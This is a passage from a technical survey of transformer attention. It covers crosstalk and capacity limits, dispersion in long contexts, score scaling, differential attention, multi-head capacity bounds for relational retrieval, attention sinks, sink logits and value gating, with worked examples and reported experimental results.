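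Linear attention can handle only about twice as many keys when they are arranged optimally rather than at random. For $T$ keys in $p$ dimensions, the earlier bound on average squared overlap is $(T-p)/(p(T-1))$. Multiplying by the $T-1$ distractors gives a noise power of $(T-p)/p$ relative to the signal, which is below 1 only if $T < 2p$. *Kernelized Linear Attention* (2026) arrives at this limit. With random keys, noise power equals signal power at about $T = p$, so in 64 dimensions the best arrangement raises the limit from about 64 keys to 128.

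Zhong and colleagues also consider a plain ReLU, which halves the noise power by removing the negative scores. A higher threshold would remove much more noise. In the worked example with one feature per position, a threshold of 4 lets through the match and, on average, only 0.03 of the 1,000 distractors, so softmax is not the best possible filter for this example. But the threshold has to be set in advance to suit the size of the scores, and with two features per position, a threshold of 4 would let through about 23 distractors.

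The evidence from training is preliminary. Zhong and colleagues trained models the size of GPT-2 Small, some with linear attention coefficients and others with exponential ones. In both, they normalised each head's output instead of dividing by the softmax denominator. Merging all the heads of a layer into a single wide head lowered the validation loss with linear coefficients but raised it with exponential ones. We would expect this if linear attention is short of dimensions and exponential attention is not, but we can't tell from the loss whether crosstalk caused the difference.

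### The connection to Hopfield networks

The comparison of attention with associative memory builds on Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*. A Hopfield network stores a set of patterns and recovers one of them from an incomplete or noisy version. The classical network with $d$ units can hold only about $0.138\,d$ random patterns if one tolerates small errors. Ramsauer and colleagues introduced a version with continuous values that updates its current state $\xi$ by

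$$\xi^{\text{new}} = X\,\text{softmax}(\beta X^\top \xi),$$

where the columns of $X$ are the stored patterns. If the patterns are a head's keys, $\xi$ is its query and $\beta = 1/\sqrt{d_k}$, then one update followed by multiplication with a value matrix is transformer attention.

They define the separation $\Delta_i$ of a pattern $x_i$ as the difference between its dot product with itself and its largest dot product with any other pattern. The update has a fixed point near a well-separated pattern, at a distance of at most

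$$2e\,(N-1)\,M\,e^{-\beta \Delta_i},$$

where $M$ is the length of the longest pattern. The error therefore shrinks exponentially with the separation. Keeping it small requires $\beta\Delta_i$ to exceed $\log N$ by some margin, so the logarithmic gap reappears here.

Ramsauer and colleagues also prove that the number of random patterns the network can store grows exponentially with the dimension, but the guaranteed number is small in the two examples they work out. With a failure probability of 0.001, their formula gives at least 7 patterns in 20 dimensions, and at least 11 in 75 dimensions with shorter patterns. The true capacity may be far higher. Both examples fix $\beta$ at 1, whereas in a standard attention head $\beta$ falls as the head gets wider, which is why Adler and Zhong's group find that the dimension must grow as $(\log N)^2$, not just as $\log N$.

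If no pattern is well separated, the state moves close to the average of all of them. If a few patterns resemble one another but differ from the rest, it can settle near the average of that group. Similarly, keys with heavily overlapping features can act as one in an attention head, so the head finds the right group of positions but blends their values. Sparse alternatives to softmax, which can assign weights of exactly zero, avoid the leftover mixing between well-separated patterns. *Sparse and Structured Hopfield Networks* (2024) shows that they permit exact retrieval while keeping exponential capacity.

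### Dispersion in long contexts

In the worked example, the match's weight falls as the context grows even when every distractor scores exactly 0. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, prove that this must eventually happen in any trained transformer of the usual kind. If the highest and lowest of $n$ scores differ by $\delta$, every attention weight lies between

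$$\frac{e^{-\delta}}{n} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{e^{\delta}}{n}.$$

With a finite vocabulary and fixed parameters, every head's attention scores stay within fixed bounds, however long the input is. If a head attends over the whole context, each of its attention weights must therefore approach zero as the input length $n$ grows, an effect called dispersion.

When it sets in depends on $\delta$. Veličković and colleagues measured $\delta$ on a code file of about 4,000 tokens. In Gemma 2B, an open model from Google, it ranged from 2.28 to 14.78 across heads and averaged 5.69. In Gemma 7B, it averaged 5.82 and reached 32.74. A head with a spread of 5.69 cannot give any one of 4,000 positions more than about 7% of its attention. For the head with a spread of 14.78, the bound imposes no practical limit at this length. The averages don't show that heads fail, since many heads may work without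 singling out one token.

A head could learn a larger spread, but that takes larger query and key weights. Veličković and colleagues suggest that noise in the training data discourages very large weights, and that the training signal fades once attention is sharp enough. A head would then learn a spread little larger than the sequence lengths in training require.

They tested this with a small network whose single attention head had to find the largest item in a set. They trained it on sets of up to 16 items and tested it on larger ones. They also tried an adaptive temperature, which sharpens the attention weights at test time when they are too evenly spread.

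| Items | Accuracy with ordinary softmax | Accuracy with adaptive temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| 128 | 89.7% | 89.9% |
| 1,024 | 53.8% | 57.7% |
| 16,384 | 12.4% | 14.0% |

Dispersion may not account for the whole decline. The items came from the same distribution at every size, so in larger sets the runner-up lies closer to the maximum and the head has to detect a smaller difference. Sharpening the weights cannot help when the wrong item has the highest score, which may be why the adaptive temperature recovers so little. It helped Gemma 2B more, improving results on nearly all of the thirty algorithmic tasks in a benchmark. Veličković and colleagues also applied it while fine-tuning that model, so training could adjust the model's queries and keys to it.

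Dispersion doesn't depend on superposition, though crosstalk brings it on sooner, as the worked example shows.

### Scaling the scores with context length

Since the required gap grows with $\log n$, an obvious remedy is to multiply the scores by $\log n$. A gap of $\Delta$ then becomes $\Delta \log n$, and the match's weight against $n$ equal distractors becomes

$$\frac{n^{\Delta}}{n^{\Delta} + n} = \frac{1}{1 + n^{1-\Delta}}.$$

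Any gap above 1 now gives the match most of the weight at every length. Chiang and Cholak (2022) proposed this scaling in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*. In machine translation, it made no significant difference when training and test sentences had similar lengths, but it helped significantly when they trained on sentences of up to 20 tokens and tested on longer ones.

*Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention* (Nakanishi, 2025) applied length-dependent scaling to language models. The loss fell faster during pretraining, and the models became better at retrieving key information from long contexts. Models that used the method from the start generalised best to longer texts, but those that switched during or after pretraining also benefited somewhat. The number of tokens that a position can attend to grows from one position to the next, so *Softplus Attention with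 Re-weighting Boosts Length Extrapolation in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the logarithm of that number instead of the length of the whole sequence.

The right factor depends on the set of scores and is not always $\log n$. Earlier analyses recommended factors from $(\log n)^{1/2}$ to $(\log n)^2$. *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention* (Hayase and Karakida, 2026) explains the disagreement by counting how many competitors lie within each distance of the highest score. This count determines a critical scale for the factor. Below it, softmax fails to separate the leading candidates, and above it, nearly all the weight collapses onto very few positions. The critical scale is $\log n$ when $n$ distractors all lie the same distance below the match, but crosstalk spreads the distractors out and places some of them closer to the top.

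Scaling the scores multiplies crosstalk along with the match, so it cannot change their order. In the worked example with two features per position and 1,000 distractors, doubling all scores raises the match's weight from 0.29 to about 0.75. With five features per position, the best distractor typically outscores the match by about 8, and doubling widens that gap to about 16.

*SSA* (2025) describes such a failure in models that learn a task from numerical examples in the prompt. When the prompt contains unusually large numbers, attention collapses onto a single token, whether or not it is relevant. The cause there is large magnitude rather than overlap between features, but a very strong feature with only a slight overlap would produce the same kind of score, and a sharper softmax would make the error worse.

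### Subtracting a second attention map

Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Differential Transformer*, try to remove the unwanted attention instead of sharpening the rest. Each head computes two sets of queries and keys and subtracts one set of attention weights from the other:

$$\left(\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q_1 K_1^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right) - \lambda\,\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q_2 K_2^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)\right) V,$$

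where $\lambda$ is learned. They compare this to a differential amplifier, an electronic circuit that outputs the difference between two signals and so cancels noise common to both. The subtraction also allows weights of zero or below, which softmax alone does not.

How much crosstalk this removes depends on what the two maps have in common. In the worked example with one feature per position and 1,000 distractors, the distractors hold 0.36 of the weight. If the second map is completely flat and $\lambda$ is 0.36, the subtraction removes the distractors' average weight and leaves only the differences between them. The signal-to-noise ratio then rises from 1.8 to about 44 if all distractors have the same value vector, but only from 35 to 44 if their values point in unrelated directions.

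The subtraction would cancel the remaining differences only if the second map gave high weights to the same distractors as the first. Overlap already in the residual stream could cause this, since both maps read from it. Crosstalk that arises in the projections may differ between the maps, because each has its own query and key matrices. Subtracting unrelated noise increases the total noise.

Veličković and colleagues doubt that the method avoids dispersion, since the subtraction comes after both softmaxes. With 10,000 distractors in the worked example, the match has a weight of 0.15 before the subtraction, and removing the background doesn't raise it. *Understanding Differential Transformer Unchains Pretrained Self-Attentions* (2025) reports that the method also uses significantly more computation and peak memory than ordinary attention with the same number of parameters. *Grouped Differential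 Attention* (2025) assigns more heads to signal than to noise, so several signal maps share each noise map.

Researchers disagree about whether differential attention works by cancelling noise. *NDT* (2026) accepts that the method performs well but proposes that the two attention maps specialise in different aspects of the text, and builds a sentiment analysis model that combines its maps constructively instead of subtracting them. Better performance alone cannot distinguish between these explanations. If differential attention cancels noise, the two maps of a trained head should put weight on the same irrelevant positions, and removing the second map should restore attention to them.

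## How many relations a layer's queries and keys can hold

In the worked example on softmax, each query already carried the signature of the item it should match. A trained layer has to produce that signature from the residual stream, so its query and key matrices must store which item goes with which. Adler analyses how many of these pairings one layer can store. Interference sets the limit, and in this analysis a layer stores more pairings if it divides its dimensions among several heads, even when every query has only one correct target.

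### Relational Graph Recognition

Adler defines the Relational Graph Recognition task for this purpose. It has a vocabulary of $m$ items and $m'$ directed relations between them. A context is any selection of items, one per position. The layer must find the related items of every item in the context, and it must do this for every possible context with the same weights. For example, if there is a relation from "Paris" to "France", a query at "Paris" should find "France" whenever both are in the context.

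Each item has a fixed embedding with $d_{\text{model}}$ dimensions that replaces the residual stream. In the basic version of the model, every head computes the unscaled dot product of query and key for each pair of positions. For each pair, the layer takes the highest score across heads and marks the pair as related if that score exceeds a fixed threshold. This version has no softmax, value vectors or positional encodings.

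The limited resource is the combined width of the keys of all heads, which Adler calls the total key dimension, $D_K = h\,d_k$ for a layer with $h$ heads. Dividing the same $D_K$ among more heads does not change the number of query and key parameters or, in practice, the amount of computation needed for the scores. Most of the results concern permutation graphs, in which every item has exactly one target and no two items share a target, so $m' = m$. No query in such a graph needs to attend to two positions, so the usual explanation for having several heads does not apply.

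### A lower bound from counting

There are $m(m-1)$ ordered pairs of different items, and therefore $\binom{m(m-1)}{m'}$ possible sets of $m'$ relations. Two different sets need two different parameter settings, since they require different answers in some context. The query and key matrices of all heads together contain $2\,d_{\text{model}} D_K$ numbers. If each number has $b$ bits of usable precision, a layer that can store any of these sets must satisfy

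$$2b\,d_{\text{model}} D_K \;\ge\; \log_2 \binom{m(m-1)}{m'} - O(1).$$

The logarithm on the right grows as $m' \log(m^2/m')$, so

$$D_K = \Omega\!\left(\frac{m'}{d_{\text{model}}}\,\log\frac{m^2}{m'}\right),$$

where $\Omega$ means "grows at least in proportion to". Adler proves the same bound without limiting the precision, provided that every score clears the threshold by a fixed margin and the weights and embeddings stay within fixed bounds.

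A layer of GPT-2 Small has 12 heads of 64 dimensions, so $D_K$ and $d_{\text{model}}$ are both 768, and the query and key matrices contain about 1.2 million numbers. Specifying one arbitrary relation among 50,000 tokens takes about 17 bits. At one usable bit per number, the layer could hold at most about 70,000 such relations. This limit would be higher if each number carried more bits.

### Constructions with random signatures

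Suppose first that every item has its own dimension in the embedding, so that $d_{\text{model}} = m$. One head is then enough for a permutation graph, again using each item's random signature as its key and its target's signature as its query. Without the usual scaling, a match scores $d_k$ and a typical mismatch scores about $\pm\sqrt{d_k}$. The threshold is half of $d_k$, which is 64 for a head with 128 dimensions. There are about half a million pairs of signatures among 1,000 items, and by a standard probability bound, the chance that any pair scores above 64 is under 6%.

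This chance falls exponentially with $d_k$, whereas the number of pairs grows only as $m^2$, so a head dimension proportional to $\log m$ is enough. This matches the lower bound up to a constant. A threshold that works for all pairs in the vocabulary also works in every context, because a smaller context only removes candidates.

Now let the embeddings be random unit vectors with far fewer dimensions than there are items. The query matrix has to turn the embedding $x_i$ into the signature of item $i$'s target, which is $w_{\pi(i)}$ if $\pi(i)$ denotes the target. It can do so by storing the product of embedding and signature for every item that the head serves. The query is then

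$$q_i = w_{\pi(i)} + \sum_{s \ne i} (x_i \cdot x_s)\, w_{\pi(s)},$$

where the sum contains the signatures of other items' targets, which leak in because the embeddings overlap. Each overlap is about $1/\sqrt{d_{\text{model}}}$. If the head serves $B$ items, the squared length of the leaked part is about $B/d_{\text{model}}$ times that of the correct signature. The keys have the same problem.

### Why more heads reduce the interference

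Adler lets each head serve only part of the vocabulary, so that fewer signatures leak into its queries and keys. Narrower heads have less room to tell signatures apart, however, so there is a best number of heads. A rough estimate shows where it lies. With leakage on both sides, a typical mismatch scores about $\sqrt{d_k}\,(1 + B/d_{\text{model}})$, compared with $d_k$ for a match. Substituting $d_k = D_K/h$ and $B = m/h$ gives

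$$\frac{\text{match}}{\text{typical mismatch}} \approx \frac{\sqrt{D_K\,h}}{h + m/d_{\text{model}}},$$

which is largest when $h = m/d_{\text{model}}$. The following values are for 4,096 items, 512 embedding dimensions and a total key dimension of 512.

| Heads | Dimensions per head | Items per head | Match relative to typical mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | 4,096 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 256 | 2,048 | 3.2 |
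| 8 | 64 | 512 | 4.0 |
| 32 | 16 | 128 | 3.2 |
| 64 | 8 | 64 | 2.5 |

(The estimate leaves out a smaller error from chance correlations among the embeddings, which wider heads do not reduce.)

The formal construction uses the same number of heads, $m/d_{\text{model}}$, each with a dimension proportional to $\log m$. This gives $D_K = \Theta((m/d_{\text{model}}) \log m)$, which matches the lower bound for permutation graphs ($\Theta$ means "grows in proportion to"). For other graphs, Adler divides the relations into groups in which no two relations share a starting item or a target, and assigns each group to a head. The required $D_K$ is then at most proportional to $(m'/d_{\text{model}} + \Delta)\log m'$, where $\Delta$ is the largest number of relations that start or end at any one item.

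With a single head, the same method needs $D_K$ to grow as $(m/d_{\text{model}})^2 \log m$. Adler notes that this isn't a limit on every single-head design, and a different design does better when $m$ is large. A head with $d_k = d_{\text{model}}$ doesn't need signatures, because its QK circuit can be any $d_{\text{model}} \times d_{\text{model}}$ matrix, including the sum of the outer products of each relation's two embeddings. A match then scores about 1, and the crosstalk from the other relations is about $\sqrt{m}/d_{\text{model}}$. For random embeddings, this head can hold on the order of $d_{\text{model}}^2/\log m$ relations, and at that number its total key dimension is within a constant factor of the lower bound. The advantage of several heads therefore holds for the signature method over part of the range, not for attention in general.

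### The need for a nonlinearity

Dividing the budget would achieve nothing if the layer simply added the scores of its heads, because

$$\sum_{k=1}^{h} q^{(k)} \cdot k^{(k)} = \left[q^{(1)}, \dots, q^{(h)}\right] \cdot \left[k^{(1)}, \dots, k^{(h)}\right].$$

The right side is the score of one head of width $D_K$. Taking the maximum instead keeps the other heads' small unwanted scores from adding up.

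In the version with softmax, each head normalises its scores over the context, and the layer adds the resulting attention weights and applies a threshold of ½. As in the previous section, the match must outscore all the distractors in the context, so each head needs a dimension proportional to $(\log m)^2$. The total becomes $\Theta((m/d_{\text{model}})(\log m)^2)$. Adler leaves open whether the extra logarithm is necessary.

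This version also requires the context to be much longer than the number of heads. A head that doesn't serve the current item still distributes a total weight of 1 across the positions. With 8 heads and 16 positions, the seven other heads add an average of 0.44 to each position, which is uncomfortably close to the threshold. In a trained transformer, such heads could put their weight on an attention sink.

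Adler suggests that the collapse into one wide head also explains why linear attention often performs worse than softmax. But each head in an actual layer has its own value and output matrices, so linear attention heads can still write different things, and their outputs don't reduce to those of a single head.

### Experiments

The first experiments train the basic model on permutation graphs with 64 to 512 items and 16 to 64 embedding dimensions. The embeddings are random and frozen, so training can change only the query and key matrices and the threshold. Each context contains 16 items. Adler varied the number of heads from 1 to 64 and looked for the smallest $D_K$ that reached an average F1 of 0.99 over ten runs. (F1 is a measure of accuracy that equals 1 only if the layer reports every relation and no false ones.)

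Performance rose abruptly within a narrow range of $D_K$. The minimum followed

$$D_K^\star \approx 1.19\,\frac{m \log m}{d_{\text{model}}},$$

with $R^2 = 0.944$, so the formula accounts for about 94% of the variation. Without three cases in which the embeddings had only 16 dimensions, the constant was 0.966 and $R^2$ was 0.992. The best number of heads also increased with compression, roughly as $1.65\,m/d_{\text{model}} - 6.64$, though with more scatter ($R^2 = 0.824$). The fit gives about 7 heads at 8 items per embedding dimension and about 46 at 32. The heads at the minimum were narrow, with between 5 and 24 dimensions.

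Two further series tested the formula. In the first, the vocabulary grew from 128 to 4,096 items with $m/d_{\text{model}}$ fixed at 8, and the required $D_K$ increased only slowly, roughly as $\log m$ from 512 items onwards. In the second, the vocabulary stayed at 128 items while the number of targets per item increased, and the required $D_K$ grew with the number of relations, as the bound implies.

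Part of the advantage of using several heads in these experiments comes from having more independent parameters, rather than from lower interference. Widening a single head beyond $d_{\text{model}}$ gains nothing, because its QK circuit still has only $d_{\text{model}}^2$ entries. With 512 items and 16 embedding dimensions, the fitted minimum is over 200 total key dimensions, but a single head of any width has at most 256 independent parameters to represent 512 relations. Several heads have more when the total key dimension exceeds $d_{\text{model}}$.

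With softmax added, the abrupt rise occurred at a larger $D_K$, and several heads again did better than one in all but the least compressed case. Adler also added a frozen random value matrix to the basic model and trained the layer to retrieve the target's value. With 64 items and 16 embedding dimensions, a single head's error stayed high however large $D_K$ became, while models with four or more heads reduced the error sharply. With 32 embedding dimensions, one head was competitive and sometimes did better than 16 very narrow ones, but 4 or 8 heads reached the lowest error.

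The most realistic experiment uses a complete one-layer transformer block with frozen GPT-2 embeddings for 6,144 common tokens. Each of the 16 context slots contains the sum of two token embeddings. Suppose the stored target of "cat" is "lamp", and one slot contains "lamp" and "river". Given "cat" as the query, the model should find this slot and output "river". It must learn the relation from "cat" to "lamp" in training, but the token paired with "lamp" changes from one example to the next.

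At every total key dimension $D_K$ from 64 to 512, splitting the dimensions among several heads improved accuracy, and with enough heads the model was nearly perfect at 512. At a $D_K$ of 64, eight heads of 8 dimensions each did worse than fewer, wider heads. With a single head of 256 or more dimensions, some runs collapsed to near-zero accuracy and the others levelled off at about 81%. The collapses point to a training problem, since a wider head can represent everything that a narrower one can.

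Single heads stay below $d_{\text{model}}$ here, so the limit on their free parameters doesn't explain the result. But extra heads could also help with another part of the task. If the stored target of "dog" is "river", the same slot should produce "lamp" for the query "dog". Attending to the slot yields the same value vector for both queries, so the layer has to use the stored relation a second time to suppress the word it searched for. One head might find the slot, for example, while another attends to the query word itself and subtracts its stored target. The experiment therefore doesn't show that lower interference in the scores accounts for the whole improvement.

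### The older case against small heads

In *Low-Rank Bottleneck in Multi-head Attention Models*, Bhojanapalli, Yun and colleagues (2020) had earlier warned against making heads too narrow. They studied which patterns of attention weights a head can produce on a single sequence of $n$ tokens. If the head dimension is at least $n$ and the embeddings are linearly independent, the head can produce any pattern of positive weights, given suitable query and key matrices. If the dimension is smaller than $n$, there are some sequences on which the head cannot produce every such pattern.

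They connect this result to BERT-large, a language model with 1,024 embedding dimensions that trained mostly on sequences of 128 tokens. With 8 heads, each head has 128 dimensions, matching the sequence length. Going from 8 to 32 heads at the same model size lowered its F1 on the question-answering benchmark SQuAD from 90.89 to 90.45. This small drop agrees with the theorem but doesn't show that BERT needed attention patterns that narrow heads cannot produce.

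Bhojanapalli and colleagues require a head to reproduce exact weights, such as 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, in any arrangement, whereas Adler requires only that the right item stand out, for which a few random signature entries per item are enough. Narrow heads also work poorly when the comparison depends on every coordinate of the input. *Customizing the Inductive Biases of Softmax Attention using Structured Matrices* (2025) reports that transformers could not learn regression from examples in the context unless the head dimension was nearly as large as the input dimension. Signatures provide a shortcut for a discrete vocabulary but not for continuous inputs.

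The papers agree more about the total, $D_K$. Bhojanapalli and colleagues propose fixing the head dimension and adding heads freely, which raises $D_K$ above $d_{\text{model}}$. With this change, a model with 512 embedding dimensions matched BERT-large. This fits Adler's bound, in which a smaller embedding requires a larger $D_K$.

### How far the model carries over to transformers

The lower bound applies to arbitrary relations, but many relations in language follow a rule. The copy-suppression head in GPT-2 Small, for example, matches almost every token in the vocabulary with itself, although it has only 64 dimensions. Storing 50,000 arbitrary one-to-one relations would take about 700 dimensions by the formula $m \log m/d_{\text{model}}$. The head needs far fewer because a single matrix can apply the same rule to every token.

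Adler suggests including positions by treating each combination of token and position as a separate item. With 50,000 tokens and 1,000 positions, that makes 50 million items, but a rule such as "attend to the previous token" needs very few parameters.

The bound also assumes that the embeddings do not depend on the relations, so it can't hold in general for a model that learns its embeddings, although Adler writes that it still applies. Suppose training gives each embedding two parts, the item's own signature and the signature of its target. One head can then read its keys from the first part and its queries from the second, and recover every relation with a dimension proportional to $\log m$. The embeddings now store the relations, without increasing $D_K$. In a deeper model, earlier layers could also store them. For instance, an MLP layer could add a signature for "France" to the residual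 stream when "Paris" is present. The bound limits the information in one layer's query and key matrices, but attention can use relations stored elsewhere.

Other simplifications make the task easier than real attention. Except in the GPT-2 experiment, each position contains a single item, so crosstalk from many active features doesn't build up. Random embeddings also overlap only by chance, whereas those of related words overlap systematically. Adler expects realistic embeddings to cause more interference.

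Adler uses the term "Semantic Stability Gap" for interference between attention circuits that share a layer. The term comes from Beton and Chana's preprint *Mind the Gap* (2026), where it means the number of facts at which retrieval from a linear associative memory falls to nearly random accuracy. This memory stores new facts while a model is running, by adding one product of key and value per fact to a shared matrix. With 384-dimensional sentence embeddings, accuracy fell this far after about 20 to 75 facts at moderate similarity, and after as few as 5 when the average cosine between keys was above 0.6. Beton and Chana state that the failure does not concern attention capacity. Their results show how quickly similar keys can overload a linear memory, but provide no evidence about how many attention circuits can coexist.

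### Pruning and shared keys

Adler also lists observations of trained models that are consistent with the theory. Researchers can remove many heads from a trained model with little loss, which could mean that the layer had more capacity than it used. But if removing heads did a lot of harm, that could equally mean the layer was at its limit, so pruning doesn't test the theory. Spare capacity is also in some tension with the proposal that models have so many heads because they need the capacity.

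The best heads in the basic experiments were also narrower than those in the language models discussed here, with 5 to 24 dimensions compared with 64 or 128. Softmax accounts for some of the difference, and the many features at each position in a real model may account for more.

Multi-query attention, in which all heads of a layer share one set of keys and values, makes models faster but lowers their quality. Grouped-query attention, in which each set of keys and values serves only some of the heads, recovers the lost quality. Adler interprets the drop and recovery in quality as a loss and recovery of key capacity. However, sharing keys leaves the query matrices intact, so a layer with 32 query heads and one shared key head keeps just over half of its query and key parameters. By the counting bound alone, it could still store about half as many relations as before. Both methods also share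 values, which could lower quality by itself. Sharing keys while keeping separate values for each head would test Adler's explanation more directly.

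## How interference in the values reaches a head's output

Crosstalk in the attention scores can misdirect a head, but a head that attends to exactly the right position can still write unwanted content.

### A weighted average keeps unwanted content

For given attention weights, a head's output is a linear function of its value vectors, $y_i = \sum_j a_{ij} v_j$. Suppose position $j$ contains feature $r$ at strength $f_{jr}$, and the value matrix turns the feature's direction $u_r$ into $w_r = W_V u_r$, which for simplicity has length 1. Reading feature $p$ from the output gives

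$$w_p \cdot y_i = \sum_j a_{ij} \Big( f_{jp} + \sum_{r \neq p} f_{jr}\,(w_p \cdot w_r) \Big).$$

Sharper attention to a position therefore strengthens the wanted feature and the overlap terms alike.

Suppose a head should copy the feature "France" from the token "Paris". The value there contains "France" at strength 1, "capital city" at strength 1, and "fashion" at strength 2. "Capital city" has an overlap of 0.3 with "France", and "fashion" has an overlap of 0.2. With all the attention on "Paris", the reading for "France" is 1 + (1 × 0.3) + (2 × 0.2) = 1.7.

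When a head attends partly to distractors, it adds their content to its output. Suppose that "Paris" contains only "France" and "Berlin" contains only "Germany", both at strength 1, and that the two features overlap by 0.3. If the head puts 0.7 of its attention on "Paris" and 0.3 on "Berlin", the reading for "France" is 0.7 + 0.09 = 0.79, and the reading for "Germany" is 0.3 + 0.21 = 0.51. Misplaced attention accounts for 0.3 of the reading for "Germany", and overlap accounts for the other 0.21.

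Overlap usually causes less interference in the values than in the scores, because the sum runs over single features rather than pairs. With ten active features at strength 1 in random directions and 64 dimensions, the nine unwanted features add noise of about $\sqrt{9}/8 \approx 0.38$, compared with 1.24 for a score with ten active features in both the query and the key. Averaging can also reduce interference. If a head attends equally to $m$ positions that all contain the wanted feature, that feature keeps its strength while unrelated content shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{m}$.

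But values have no counterpart to the softmax, which suppresses weak crosstalk in the scores. The value and output matrices can shrink a direction that the head never needs, but they can't remove a feature at one position and keep it at another if its direction is the same at both. A later MLP layer can apply a threshold, but only after the head has summed the contributions from all positions. Wang calls the missing ability noise filtering and cites theoretical work in which a threshold reduces interference below the lowest level that a linear readout can reach.

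### Attention sinks as a way to write nothing

Because attention weights sum to one, a head also produces an output when the context contains nothing relevant. If no country appears in the text, the head in the example still averages the values of the tokens that are there.

Trained models get around this by making the value at the attention sink very small. If that value is exactly zero, the output is

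$$y_i = (1 - a_{\text{sink}}) \sum_{j \neq \text{sink}} a'_{ij}\, v_j,$$

where the weights $a'_{ij}$ are the head's attention weights for the other positions, rescaled to sum to one. The factor $1 - a_{\text{sink}}$ lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the query, so a sink works as an implicit gate, as *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) describes it.

Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, prove that a sink used in this way must have a small value. If it receives a weight of at least $1 - \varepsilon$, the longest value in the context has length $V_{\max}$, and the head's output has length at most $\delta$, then

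$$\lVert v_{\text{sink}} \rVert \le \frac{\delta + \varepsilon V_{\max}}{1 - \varepsilon}.$$

For example, if the sink gets 95% of the attention and the longest value has length 10, an output no longer than 0.1 requires a sink value no longer than about 0.63.

Like retrieval, the workaround depends on how far the sink's score exceeds the other scores before the softmax. If the sink scores 8 and 1,000 other positions score 0, the sink gets about three quarters of the attention weight, and the other positions still add about a quarter of their average value to the head's output.

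A head that puts a high attention weight on the first token isn't necessarily idle, because some sinks have a different function. In the image model DINOv2, Fesser and colleagues found one group of sinks with values less than a fifth of the usual length. In another group, the values had ordinary length, so the head added nearly the same vector at every position that attended to the sink. They call this broadcasting.

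### Sink logits

A more direct solution is to give each head a position that no token occupies, with a value of zero. The attention weights then become

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\exp(b) + \sum_{m \le i} \exp(s_{im})},$$

where $b$ is a learned number for each head, called a sink logit. The weights of the real tokens now sum to less than one, and the missing share contributes nothing to the output. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models use this method.

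Wang trained language models with and without a sink logit. At 124 million parameters, the model without one put 6.0% of its attention on the first token, whose value vector was on average 0.42 times as long as those of later tokens. The model with a sink logit put 0.5% on the first token, whose value vector was of ordinary length, and 31% on the empty position that the sink logit adds. At 350 million parameters, the empty position received 53%.

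A learned sink token, whose value need not be zero, helped much less than the sink logit. In models with 10 million parameters, the token lowered the loss by 0.0025 ± 0.0041 nats, compared with 0.0185 ± 0.0033 for the logit. The ± figures are standard errors over three training runs.

The results are less clear in larger models. In gpt-oss-20b, the empty position receives 34% of the attention in layers that attend to the whole context, and 48% in layers that attend only to nearby tokens. But six of the twelve whole-context layers still put 9% to 17% of their attention on the first token. The first token's value vector in those layers is at least as long as usual, so they may use it for broadcasting. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) also reports that the first token remained a sink in several heads after a sink logit was added. Perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, did not improve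 consistently, so the sink logit was left out of the model.

*Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, reports that sinks do disappear when each head has its own learned key and value. Because the learned value can be nonzero, it can replace a broadcasting sink as well as an idle one, which might explain the difference.

### Gating the values

A sink logit lets a head write less, but it doesn't change the content of what the head reads. A value gate does this by multiplying each value by a number $g_j$ between 0 and 1 that depends on the value itself. Wang shows that such a gate has two effects. Let $Z_i = \sum_j g_j a_{ij}$ be the average gate value, weighted by attention, and let $r_{ij} = g_j a_{ij} / Z_i$. In place of $y_i$, the head then returns

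$$y'_i = \sum_{j \le i} g_j a_{ij} v_j = Z_i \sum_{j \le i} r_{ij} v_j.$$

The new weights $r_{ij}$ again sum to one, so the gate redistributes attention among the positions and then scales the whole output by $Z_i$. Suppose a head puts 0.7 of its attention on the right token and 0.3 on a comma, with gates of 0.9 and 0.1. Then $Z_i = 0.66$, and the new weights are about 0.95 and 0.05. *The Gating Mechanism of KV Cache Eviction* (2026) makes the same distinction between gates on values, which remove content without renormalising, and gates on scores, which only move attention elsewhere.

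Wang tests two gates. The norm gate depends only on the length of the value,

$$g_j = \sigma\!\left(8\left(\frac{\lVert v_j \rVert}{\sqrt{d_k}} - \tau\right)\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to one between 0 and 1, and $\tau$ is a learned threshold for each head. The projection gate, $g_j = \sigma(w \cdot v_j + b)$, depends on how far the value points in a learned direction $w$.

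Neither gate can separate features within one value. In the first "Paris" example, a gate multiplies the wanted 1 and the unwanted 0.7 by the same number. The gates also don't depend on the query, so they can't close for "Berlin" only when the question is about France. They help when a value is of little use to the head regardless of the query.

The scaling by $Z_i$ is essential. Wang also trained models in which the norm gate only redistributed attention. The gate stayed almost fully open, averaging at least 0.987 at each of three model sizes, and the loss did not improve beyond the variation between training runs. Wang concludes that models use value gates to remove content, not to move attention elsewhere. But an abstaining head also produces a smaller output, and Wang counts all scaling by a value gate as filtering because the values determine it. The distinction between abstention and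 filtering therefore depends partly on how they are defined.

### How much each mechanism contributes

To separate the two benefits, Wang measured how much adding a sink logit lowers the loss and how much then adding a gate lowers it further. The models had 10 to 350 million parameters and trained on educational web text, with three random seeds per variant. Models with the same seed saw the same data in the same order.

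| Parameters | Sink logit alone | Further gain from norm gate | Further gain from projection gate | Projection gate's share of combined gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10M | 0.0185 | −0.0008 | 0.0036 | 16% |
| 50M | 0.0068 | 0.0030 | 0.0065 | 49% |
| 124M | 0.0052 | 0.0036 | 0.0054 | 51% |
| 350M | 0.0103 | 0.0084 | 0.0089 | 46% |

Wang concludes that gating helps small models almost entirely through abstention, but that at 350 million parameters filtering contributes about as much as abstention. Wang proposes that larger models imitate abstention better with their own attention sinks, so they gain less from a sink logit. The 350M baseline does have a stronger sink than the 124M one. It puts 11% of its attention on the first token, whose value vector is 0.36 times the usual length.

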